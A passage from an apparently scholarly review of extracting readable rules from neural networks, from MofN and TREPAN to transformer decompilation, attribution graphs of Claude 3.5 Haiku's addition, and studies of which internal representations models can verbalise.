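2. **Rules inferred from behaviour will beat self-reports.** This happened with soybean diseases and with the students who graded imaginary lecturers. In the letter-string experiment, the stated rules captured less than a quarter of the participants' advantage over guessing. *The prediction fails if* a model's stated rules match its answers on new cases at least as well as rules that an algorithm learns from its earlier answers. Both sets of rules must use the same attributes, or the test will mostly measure who had the better vocabulary.

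3. **Extraction will need a supplied vocabulary.** Decision trees could recognise illegal chess positions only after Michie and Bain had added new attributes. People may also supply the wrong terms. Dreyfus and Dreyfus retell a legend about an army network that seemed to have learned to find tanks in photographs of woods. It had actually learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. An extraction method whose vocabulary covered only gun barrels and tracks would have missed this. *The prediction fails if* a method that starts from the network's raw inputs or internal numbers produces short, accurate rules that people can follow, with nobody choosing or naming the concepts.

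4. **Faithful accounts will be long.** R1 needed thousands of rules, and Shapiro's readable chess rules were longer than the unreadable tree. This is the least secure of the five, because PUFF managed with 55 rules and a simple equation could predict the students' grades. It depends mainly on the view that the skill has no rules. *The prediction fails if* researchers repeatedly find procedures that a person could learn in an afternoon and that match a network on almost every input, for skills that experts find hard to explain.

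5. **Rare cases will be missed.** R1 passed its test and then had trouble with orders it had not met. An overall score can hide this. If a procedure agrees with the network on 99 per cent of ordinary cases but only half of the unusual ones, and 1 case in 100 is unusual, its fidelity is still 98.5 per cent. *The prediction fails if* extracted procedures do as well on cases chosen for their rarity as on ordinary ones.

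### Why networks may turn out differently

All five predictions rest on an analogy, and a network differs from an expert in ways that could break it.

Researchers can record every intermediate number in a network. If those numbers correspond to recognisable steps, it hardly matters that the model's self-report omits the steps, and the first two predictions could be true but have little practical importance.

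If two procedures fit a trained network's answers equally well, researchers can also change an internal quantity that only one of them uses and see whether the answer changes as that procedure implies. This gives them a way to tell a procedure the network follows from one they have constructed to fit its answers. Interviews could not do this for Shapiro's chess masters, and nobody could make a similar change to a chess master's thinking.

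Researchers can run a trained network on as many cases as their computing power allows. They can also restore it to exactly the same state before every question, whereas a human expert picks up hints from the questions and gets tired. A million random cases would include about 2,000 examples of an exception that occurs once in 500 cases, so the fifth prediction should fail for exceptions of that kind. But the same sample would probably contain no example of an exception that occurs once in a billion cases, and to find one, researchers would need some idea of where to look.

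A language model's self-reports are also less trustworthy than an expert's because the model learns from a large amount of text in which people explain how they do things, so it may learn the explanation of a skill separately from the skill. Experts do this to some extent when they repeat what a textbook says, but most of them also used the textbook to learn the skill. A model could correctly describe how people do a task while doing it in a way that no person has ever described. Checking its description against a textbook would then show that the model had learned the explanation, but not how it does the task.

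The first two predictions don't apply to a network that produces no language, such as one that only chooses chess moves. Researchers can't ask it anything, so they have to start from its behaviour or its internal numbers.

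## Extracting if-then rules from neural networks

Engineers met this problem as soon as they used neural networks to avoid interviewing experts. Between 1985 and 1988, Stephen Gallant of Northeastern University developed connectionist expert systems, in which a trained neural network replaced the rules. *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) uses the example of an imaginary factory that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons. A fuel cell turns the two gases into water for the drink and electricity for the squeezer and refrigerator.

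The program had to diagnose one of eight faults or report that everything was working, using eight instruments that gave wrong readings 5 to 25 per cent of the time. Gallant listed each fault's expected readings, frequency and importance. Software turned this list into noisy examples and trained a network on them in about a minute. The network scored about 810 out of 1,000 on freshly generated examples, compared with 513 for always giving the most common answer. Gallant doubted that anyone could do as well by writing rules by hand.

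The finished knowledge base was a table of whole numbers. A smaller example of Gallant's has three possible diagnoses and three readings:

| Diagnosis | Constant | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| B | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 |

Each reading counts as +1 if it indicates a problem and −1 if it does not. The program multiplies the readings by the numbers in a row, adds the constant, and chooses the diagnosis with the highest total. Suppose readings 2 and 3 both indicate a problem and nobody has taken reading 1. The totals so far are −1 + 2 + 5 = 6 for A, −2 − 1 − 5 = −8 for B, and 1 + 3 − 4 = 0 for C. Reading 1 can change A's lead over C by only one point, so the diagnosis is A either way.

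Gallant's inference engine, MACIE, justified its conclusions with if-then rules, although the knowledge base contained none. A rule that fits this case is "if readings 2 and 3 indicate a problem, then A". Such a rule explains only one answer, so a user who wanted the whole procedure still had only the table.

Bradshaw, Fozzard and Ceci trained a network that forecast solar flares as well as an existing expert system did, and that system matched a skilled human forecaster. They suggested that a network could automate knowledge engineering. It could automate only part of the work, because a knowledge engineer also produces rules that other people can read.

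Researchers have tried two main ways of extracting if-then rules from a trained network. One is to read the rules from the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network affects another. The other is to treat the network as an oracle, running it on cases they choose and learning rules from its outputs without examining how it works. This second method is a form of rule induction with an almost unlimited supply of examples.

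### Reading rules from the weights

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, derived rules from a network's weights. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. If every unit is effectively either on or off, each one amounts to a yes-or-no rule, which can be found by working out which combinations of inputs switch the unit on.

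Earlier methods searched for every sufficient combination of inputs. The number of possible combinations doubles with each extra input, so researchers had to limit the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions in a rule and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

Towell and Shavlik noticed that many such rules were variations on one pattern. Several inputs had similar weights, and it mattered only how many of them were on. Their algorithm, MofN, therefore looks for rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". It has six steps:

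1. Group each unit's inputs by weight.
2. Give every input in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that cannot affect whether the unit switches on, or that make no difference on the training examples.
4. Retrain the thresholds with the weights fixed, because the earlier steps may have changed when units switch on.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weights and a threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the weights with simple counting.

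In one of their illustrations, three of a unit's inputs have an average weight of 6.1 and four have an average weight of 1.1. If the threshold is 11, two strong inputs are enough to reach it (12.2), but one strong input and all four weak ones are not (10.5). The weak inputs therefore never affect the outcome, and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs".

Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on two problems involving DNA sequences. One was to recognise promoters, the sites where a cell starts reading a gene, using 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between DNA that a cell uses to make a protein and DNA that it discards, using 1,000 examples. For each problem, they converted rules from the biological literature into a network and then trained it. The original rules recognised none of the 53 promoters.

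| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original rules | 50% | 61% |
| Fidelity of the MofN rules | 99% | 93% |
| Fidelity of rules that list combinations | 87% | 86% |
| Number of rules that list combinations | 322 | 364 |

For promoters, MofN reduced a network of about 3,000 connections to nine rules. One rule holds if at least two of three specified letters are in place and none of three disqualifying letters is. Other rules still contain weights, and Towell and Shavlik admitted that the set was "somewhat murky". On new cases, the MofN rules did not differ significantly in accuracy from the network in either problem.

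The rules also suggested that the twist of the DNA helix might matter less to promoters than the literature held. The trained network had stopped using the conditions that described the twist, and two other learning methods made little or no use of them.

The fidelity scores were measured on the training examples, on which the network was usually right. When the network was wrong, the MofN rules gave the same answer only 31 per cent of the time for splice junctions and 10 per cent for promoters. The rules would therefore be a poor guide to the network's mistakes, which people often most want to understand.

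MofN also needed a vocabulary supplied in advance. Because Towell and Shavlik had built the network from biologists' rules, its units had meanings before training began, such as a particular region of the promoter. They found that these meanings usually survived training. But if the original rules lacked a necessary concept, training could give an existing unit a new meaning, and its old name would mislead anyone reading the extracted rules.

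### How the rule language affects length

The MofN rules are short partly because they can count. Consider a unit that switches on when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on. As an M-of-N rule, this is one line. Plain if-then rules can only join conditions with "and", so each rule has to name ten inputs. The number of ways to choose 10 inputs from 20 is

20! ÷ (10! × 10!) = 184,756.

All of these rules are necessary, because when exactly the ten inputs in one rule are on, no other rule covers that case. Reading the list at one rule every five seconds would take more than ten days without a break. A decision tree that tests one input at a time would be even larger, with 184,756 branches ending in "on" and 167,960 ending in "off".

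The single line, the list and the tree all agree with the unit on every possible input, so each has 100 per cent fidelity. Only the single line is readable, so readability here depends entirely on whether the rule language can express counts.

The effect also appears in smaller problems. In one of Towell and Shavlik's artificial tests, a case was positive when exactly two of six conditions held. Expressing this in ordinary if-then rules takes 15 rules with six conditions each. If rules can include counts, one rule is enough, requiring that at least two but fewer than three conditions hold. In an earlier comparison, only 4 of 25 learning systems had classified every case of this problem correctly.

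Counting works well for promoters because a protein can bind to the DNA if enough of several possible bonds form, but it does not suit every problem. The decision trees for illegal chess positions needed the differences between coordinates, which counting would not have supplied.

### TREPAN: querying the network

In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that does not use the weights at all. It builds a decision tree, much as ID3 does, but takes its answers from the network:

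1. TREPAN runs the network on every training example and records its answers, which replace the true ones.
2. It chooses the branch with the most room for improvement, by multiplying the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch with 10 per cent of cases and disagreement on half of them scores 0.05. It comes before a branch with 40 per cent of cases and disagreement on a tenth, which scores 0.04.
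3. It gathers at least 1,000 cases for that branch. If there are too few training examples, it generates more by drawing a random value for each attribute, based on how common the values are in the training data, and runs the network on them.
4. It finds the single test that best separates the network's answers, then tries to improve it by adding conditions to make an M-of-N test.
5. It stops extending a branch when the network gives nearly all its cases the same answer. It stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

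Step 3 solves a problem with ordinary decision trees, which run short of examples as they branch. If 303 patients divide evenly among 16 branches, each branch has only about 19. But TREPAN draws each attribute separately, so its artificial patients may have combinations of symptoms that no real patient has. The tree may then include tests that help it match the network only on those artificial patients.

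Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a successor to ID3. C4.5 learned from the original data. The percentages below are for new cases, and the last two columns give the average number of tests per tree.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 tests | TREPAN tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
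| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, though the difference on the promoter task was not statistically significant. The extra examples probably helped, and a network's answers may also be more regular than the original data.

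Counting only the tests in TREPAN's trees makes them look simpler than they are, because one M-of-N test can contain many conditions. Its trees for protein-coding DNA still had far fewer conditions than C4.5's (36 compared with 155), but its promoter trees had about twice as many (23.8 compared with 11.2).

### Fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) reviewed this early work. *Understanding the data*, a page of notes on rule extraction, lists three ways the methods differ. *Expressive power* is the kind of rule a method can produce. *Translucency* is how far the method examines individual units instead of treating the network as a whole. The *quality* of the rules includes their accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Rules are consistent if retraining the network produces rules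 that classify new cases the same way.

Accuracy is how often the rules give the true answer, and fidelity is how often they give the same answer as the network. TREPAN's promoter trees were right more often than they agreed with the network. They disagreed with it on 14.3 per cent of cases, and because there were only two possible answers, either the tree or the network was right in each of those cases. The network was three percentage points more accurate overall, so in 8.65 per cent of all cases it must have been right and the tree wrong, and in 5.65 per cent the tree must have been right and the network wrong.

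The tree was therefore right in about two-fifths of the cases where it disagreed with the network. A biologist looking for promoters would welcome these corrections, but someone trying to find out what the network does would have to count them as errors.

High fidelity to a network does not guarantee high accuracy. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a linear formula that closely matched a network's predictions of medical insurance costs but did worse at predicting the actual costs. The paper therefore distinguishes agreement with a network from success at the network's task.

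Making rules easier to understand can reduce their fidelity to the network. Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 tests to keep them readable, and acknowledged that in some fields only a very large tree would describe a network closely. Like Towell and Shavlik before them, they measured comprehensibility by size. Neither pair tested whether a biologist could apply the rules to a new sequence, so the experiments don't show that the extracted rules were procedures people could follow.

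Rules that agree perfectly with a network on a sample may still differ from it on other inputs. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun used validity interval analysis, which works with ranges of input values instead of single cases. This method can verify that a proposed M-of-N rule is consistent with a network, but Craven and Shavlik pointed out that Thrun had no way to search for concise sets of rules.

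Exact equivalence is possible for some other kinds of model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites work by Vidal and Schiffer on random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees. Any forest can become a single tree that gives the same answer on every input. But even checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case as the models grow.

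### What happened as networks grew

*Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) reports that most methods still extracted rules from feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports experiments that fitted simple decision trees to networks' behaviour around individual cases. The trees' agreement with the networks levelled off or fell once the networks had more than two or three layers. An ordinary tree tests one attribute at a time, so it can follow a slanted or curved boundary only in many small steps.

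LIME, the method those researchers set out to improve, explains one answer at a time, as MACIE's rules do, instead of describing the whole network. It makes small changes to one case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) object that clinicians need rules they can check across all their patients, and that LIME can give different explanations of the same case when its random samples change.

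Recent attempts to describe whole networks show how hard it is to keep the rules short. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes decision trees that imitate networks controlling a group of agents, built from 100,000 recorded decisions with 50 attributes each. With a limit of 15 tests in a row, each agent's tree had about 1,800 tests, and with a limit of 20 it had about 4,200. These trees may still suit verification software. A person could learn from one that 18 per cent of its tests concern the distance to the nearest target, but could hardly use it as a procedure.

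NeuroRule is designed to produce shorter rules. It starts with a population of rule sets and scores each by how often it matches the network, then combines and alters the better ones over many generations. Kodavanti and colleagues tested NeuroRule on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data. In some experiments, they added a second score that favoured sets with fewer conditions, and they report that this made the rules much simpler. Performance fell only slightly when they used randomly generated inputs instead of the original patients' data.

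The networks were small, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. Craven and Shavlik had used up to 40 hidden units about thirty years earlier. Kodavanti and colleagues also report that the rules sometimes classified patients more accurately than the network did, especially patients with extreme values. That would be useful in a clinic, but it means the rules classified some of those patients differently from the network.

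### Turning transformers into programs

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with small transformers, the type of network used in most language models. They wrote the results in D-RASP, a language whose operations mirror a transformer's. One operation gathers information from earlier positions in a sequence, and another applies a function at each position. Their method has three stages:

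1. They rewrite the transformer as a program, giving each path that information can take its own variable. If a simplification of one component holds exactly, the program behaves identically to the transformer, but it can be enormous.
2. They remove parts of the program that have little effect on the output.
3. Where possible, they replace the remaining tables of numbers with standard operations from a library, such as "select the previous position".

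Researchers converted a four-layer transformer, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, into a program of 16,201,616 lines. After they removed the unnecessary parts, three lines remained, which count how often each character occurs and choose the one with the highest count. A one-layer transformer trained on the same task produced a 56-line program, which they also reduced to three lines.

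Another transformer had learned to sort numbers. Its program repeatedly selects the smallest number larger than the one it has just written, so it turns 10, 15, 4 and 9 into 4, 9, 10 and 15. The researchers could explain this program even though some of its operations did not match any in their library.

Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the transformer on at least 90 per cent of inputs. An input counted as a match only if every scored position in the output agreed. They trained the transformers on short sequences, then tested them on sequences of 51 to 150 items. The results depended heavily on whether a transformer could handle the longer sequences:

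| Type of task | Handled longer sequences | Successful extractions | Did not handle longer sequences | Successful extractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Because the researchers removed parts of the transformer's own computation, they have better evidence than TREPAN could provide that their programs describe how the network works. The three-line program also shows that a faithful account can be short. But people already know short methods for finding the most common character or sorting a list, so these tasks don't test whether skills that experts struggle to explain also have short, faithful accounts.

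The 90 per cent standard is also fairly lenient. A program that meets it may still differ from the transformer on one input in ten, and random test inputs would include few rare exceptions. The method also depends on a vocabulary supplied by the researchers, who chose the library and expressed the variables in terms of characters and positions.

Huang and colleagues think the extractions probably failed because of the transformers themselves, which may have learned shortcuts that no short program can express. They acknowledge that the method can also miss a short program that exists. Because a language model's training data is so varied, they doubt that anyone could reduce the whole model to a simple program, but they think it may contain short programs for particular tasks.

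## Addition in language models: the method stated and the method used

People can easily explain how to add two-digit numbers, because schools teach a written procedure for it. This makes addition a good test of self-report. A language model's training data includes many descriptions of how to add, and researchers can check whether the model adds that way.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports this check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers told the model to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and it gave 95. They then asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?" It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). When they traced its internal calculation, they found that it had used a different method.

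### An estimate and a last digit

Haiku computes the sum along parallel paths. One path estimates the total. Some of its components respond to a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and they activate others that represent a total near 92. Another path handles only the last digits. It has a component that works like an entry in a memorised table, so that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a total ending in 5. Combining the paths gives 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, also describes a third path of intermediate precision.

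The estimate can be off by as much as 4 and still pick out 95. An estimate of 100 would not be good enough, because it is equally close to 95 and 105. Rounding 36 to 40 and 59 to 60 gives exactly 100, so Haiku's estimate has to be better than rounding to the nearest ten. Haiku's method does not need to carry a 1, because an estimate of the whole total already includes it. The school method needs the carry because it adds the tens separately.

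Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs something like a table. Each component adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second, and responds only if the result is above zero. Suppose one component responded to every pair that makes 5. Call the first number's contributions *f* and the second's *g*. Then:

- for 1 + 4, *f*(1) + *g*(4) is above zero;
- for 2 + 3, *f*(2) + *g*(3) is above zero;
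- so *f*(1) + *f*(2) + *g*(3) + *g*(4) is above zero.

The last line is also the combined result for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of those two results must therefore be above zero, so the component would also respond to a total of 4 or 6. The model cannot recognise a total in one step, so it first needs components that each cover a limited set of pairs.

### Building the attribution graph

A language model's own units are hard to interpret because a single unit often takes part in several unrelated tasks. Ameisen and colleagues therefore traced the calculation through a more readable substitute:

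1. They trained a replacement for the parts of the model that process information at each position in the text. It has 30 million *features*, units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. The training favoured reproducing the original's values with few features active. On average, 235 were active for each word or piece of a word.
2. They adjusted the replacement to fit one prompt, "calc: 36+59=". They copied the original model's attention, which moves information between positions, and added a correction wherever the features failed to reproduce the original's values. On that prompt, the adjusted version gives exactly the same output as the original.
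3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the weight of the connection. A feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. Because the attention is fixed, a feature's total input is simply the sum of these contributions.
4. They worked back from the answer and discarded the parts with little influence. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
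5. They labelled the remaining features and grouped similar ones by hand.

The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features contributed to the answer and how strongly. Lindsey and colleagues also made one for the conversation in which Haiku gave its one-word answer, and found the same kinds of features.

To label the features, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature responded. A feature for a particular total makes a diagonal line, and one for last digits makes a regular grid. When they had only samples of ordinary text, they made numerous mistakes, such as labelling a feature for 6 plus 9 as one for any total ending in 5. Training produced the features without anyone choosing them, but people still had to label them, and they did so reliably only because arithmetic let them check every case.

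### Changing the calculation

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, which might work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself, setting each to the negative of its usual value.

When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, but the estimate stayed mostly intact. Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9, as if the remaining 9 had been counted twice. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, while counting the 6 twice would have given 92. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing the features for rough size weakened the estimate and left the last-digit path alone.

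A more precise result came from completing journal citations, a task that does not look like addition. The journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995, so a model can find the year for a citation by adding 36 to 1959. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used the same table entry for 6 and 9 in this task. When they replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the graph implied.

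These experiments matter because Haiku's answers cannot show which method it uses. Haiku got all 10,000 sums right, as the school method does. The school method would therefore have a fidelity of 100 per cent as a procedure extracted from Haiku, even if Haiku never carries a 1.

The interventions are also slight evidence against a hidden carry. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the ones. If the model used that method, disrupting the last-digit path should sometimes lose the carried 1 and produce an answer in the eighties, but both disrupted answers stayed in the nineties. There were only two such answers, however, and the researchers usually chose the layers where an intervention had the largest effect.

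### What the graph leaves unexplained

The replacement model for Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, so a sizeable part of the model's activity passes through corrections that nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues give no separate figure for the 36 + 59 graph. In a representative graph from a smaller research model, features accounted for 80 per cent of the influence by a lenient measure and 61 per cent by a strict one.

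The graph also takes the attention as given, so it shows that information about 36 and 59 reached the equals sign, but not why the model moved it there. This gap is minor for addition but serious elsewhere. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Haiku chose B because a feature had marked B as correct, but did not show how the model had identified the right year.

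Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The model could have a carrying step that the graphs missed.

A child could follow the procedure "estimate the total, find the last digit, and choose the nearest number that fits." It is short because it leaves out how Haiku makes the estimate. The smaller research model has 2,931 features that are prominent in two-digit addition, and a full account would have to include what each of them does.

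### Modular addition in small networks

Researchers had already found unexpected methods of adding in much smaller networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer they had trained to add modulo 113. Modular addition starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, much as a clock does, so 7 + 8 = 3 on a 12-hour clock.

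The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. The same algorithm on a 12-hour clock face, where each hour is 30 degrees, goes as follows:

1. Convert 7 to 210 degrees and 8 to 240 degrees, and represent each angle by its cosine and sine. These are about (−0.87, −0.5) for 7 and (−0.5, −0.87) for 8.
2. Combine them with the standard formulas for adding angles. The cosine of the total is (−0.87 × −0.5) − (−0.5 × −0.87) = 0. The sine is (−0.5 × −0.5) + (−0.87 × −0.87), or about 1. An angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock.
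3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its own angle and 90 degrees. The answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 each score 0.87.

That is a narrow margin, and with 113 numbers it would be far narrower, so the network repeats the calculation with other angles. If each hour counts as 150 degrees, 3 still scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the two sets of scores gives 3 a total of 2, and no other answer gets more than 1.

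Nobody had programmed trigonometry into the network. Nanda and colleagues supported their account by showing that removing the wave patterns the algorithm needs ruined the network's answers, while removing the others did little harm.

Later that year, *The Clock and the Pizza*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, showed that similar networks can learn a different algorithm. Some networks take the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 7 + 8 and 1 + 2 both equal 3. The midpoint of 7 and 8 lies towards 7.5, and the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies directly opposite, towards 1.5. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, and that line identifies the answer. If the numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre itself, which doesn't determine a line, so the network has to rely on other sets of angles.

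Fairly small changes in design and training settings determined which algorithm a network learned for modular addition, and some networks ran several versions at once. Networks that answer perfectly can therefore use different methods, and no single textbook explanation would describe all of them correctly.

### A bag of heuristics, a graph or a clock

A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argued that such models add using a "bag of heuristics". Each of many neurons promotes answers that fit a simple pattern, such as a range or a last digit, and the model produces the right answer because that answer fits the most patterns. Individual neurons match their patterns only roughly. The researchers classified one neuron as promoting results of 005 and results between 4 and 6, but the ten numbers it promotes most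 include 948 and 891 as well as 5, 05 and 005.

Ameisen and colleagues found similar heuristics in Haiku and revised the earlier description to a "graph of heuristics". The heuristics work in stages, using first properties of the two numbers, then the table entries, and finally properties of the sum. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

According to Ameisen and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark found in 2025 that parts of language models' representation of a number track its size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only those parts preserved much of the models' ability to add. These findings fit a version of the clock algorithm from the small networks.

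The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, which a model could do with a ten-hour clock. Someone looking at individual features might see that clock as a table. But Haiku also has features for totals that begin with 9 or 95, and the clock does not account for them. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide the calculation.

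### What a model can put into words

Neither account of addition explains why Haiku described a different method from the one it used. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked more generally which of a model's internal representations it can report, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how much a small change in the model's internal state at one layer would raise the chance of producing each word or word piece in its vocabulary, now or later in the text. It averages this effect over 1,000 texts so that the result reflects a general readiness to say the word rather than its use in one context. The lens can then rank the words the model is in a position to say at each point in a new text. Gurnee and colleagues call the representations it detects the J-space.

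The J-space is small, with about 25 of its words active at a typical moment, and it accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. It still largely controls what the model reports. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split each item's representation into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping the J-space part for that of another item moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

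Some steps of a calculation reach the J-space. As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, and finally 49. These are like the intermediate results that Ericsson and Simon thought people could report. The sequence does not show how the model added 4 and 17.

The clearest evidence of a calculation outside the J-space comes from line lengths. A model that continues a text with regular line breaks has to keep track of how long each line is. While Sonnet did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and an intervention that swapped any count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When Sonnet had to state the length of a line, numbers did appear. It answered 46, and the same intervention changed its answer to 65. The results were similar across 11 passages. A model can therefore use a quantity without representing it in a form it can report,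 and can convert it to that form when the task requires it.

This suggests that Haiku's estimate and table entries could have guided its answer without being available for its explanation. The evidence is indirect, because Gurnee and colleagues studied later models and did not trace 36 + 59. Their results for numbers are also ambiguous. In a test with countries, months, animals and number words, swapping one item for another produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and swaps of number words worked poorly. The models may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a way that number words do not capture.

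The lens is also limited to concepts that the model's vocabulary covers with a single word or word piece. No entry in the vocabulary means "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", so the lens could miss that step even if the model could describe it in a sentence.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the paper from the standpoint of the neuroscientific theory it draws on. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the Anthropic researchers, and the paper changed partly in response, so their commentary provides some outside scrutiny but is not a replication.

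### An omission or a recited rule

The surgeons who taught a cricothyrotomy left out steps, and a resident who followed their words alone would have been stuck. Haiku's account has no such gap. Anyone who follows it will get 95. Its fault is that it does not match the calculation that Lindsey and colleagues traced:

| Haiku's account | The attribution graph |
|---|---|
| Add 6 and 9 to get 15 | A table entry for 6 and 9 leads to a total ending in 5 |
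| Carry the 1 | No such step found |
| Add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 | No such step found |
| No mention of an estimate | Features estimate that the total is near 92 |

The first line is roughly right, and the last is an omission like the surgeons'. The middle two describe steps that Haiku apparently did not take. Better questions can fill an omission, as they did with DEC's configurers, but asking Haiku for more detail might just produce more about carrying.

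Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learned to add through whatever adjustments made its answers more accurate.

Haiku is most likely reciting a rule, since its account follows the textbook exactly, but the evidence is one reply about one sum. Researchers could test this by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6, so that Haiku answers 98, and then asking how it got that answer. If its explanations depend on its calculation, the explanation should change in a way that reflects the suppression. If it is reciting, it should still describe adding the ones and carrying, perhaps with false sums to make the total 98.

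### Whether Haiku answered a different question

Haiku's answer can be read more charitably, because "How did you get that?" is often a request for a derivation that the listener can check. A parent who sees at once that 36 + 59 is 95 may still tell a child to carry the one. If Haiku took the question as asking how addition is done, it gave a good answer, and the exchange shows little about whether it could have described its own calculation.

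This is a fair objection to any conclusion about what Haiku is *able* to report, but it does not make the reply a better source of information about the network. Haiku wrote in the first person and the past tense, and an engineer who believed it would have written down the wrong procedure, whatever the reason for the mistake.

A better-worded question would distinguish a method that works from the calculation the model performed. It should not mention estimates, because the model might agree to any plausible suggestion. Researchers could instead offer several methods, including false ones, and check whether the model's choice matches the method it uses on each kind of sum.

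Timing could also matter, because Haiku was asked about its calculation only after it had answered. In another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, Sonnet read the same passage after one of two questions. When it had to predict the next word, it correctly chose an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When it had to name the part of speech, the word appeared while it was still reading. A model might therefore be able to report more of its calculation if it is told before the sum that it will have to describe how it did it.

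Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the J-space harmed Sonnet's answers to maths problems much less when it wrote out the steps before answering than when it answered directly. The model seems to rely partly on the steps it writes. A model that writes down a carried one may therefore depend on that carry, but this is not evidence of how it adds when it answers in one word.

Even a correct description of how a model adds would now be hard to interpret. Anthropic published its account of how a model computes 36 + 59 in March 2025, and later models may have learned from it. If a model's description includes estimating the total and finding the last digit separately, it could come from that account. Researchers who train models to report their own decision rules face the same problem if people have already described those rules. A stronger test would use a skill with no published explanation,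 or change the model's method and see whether its description changes too.

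## Language models trained to report their own decision rules

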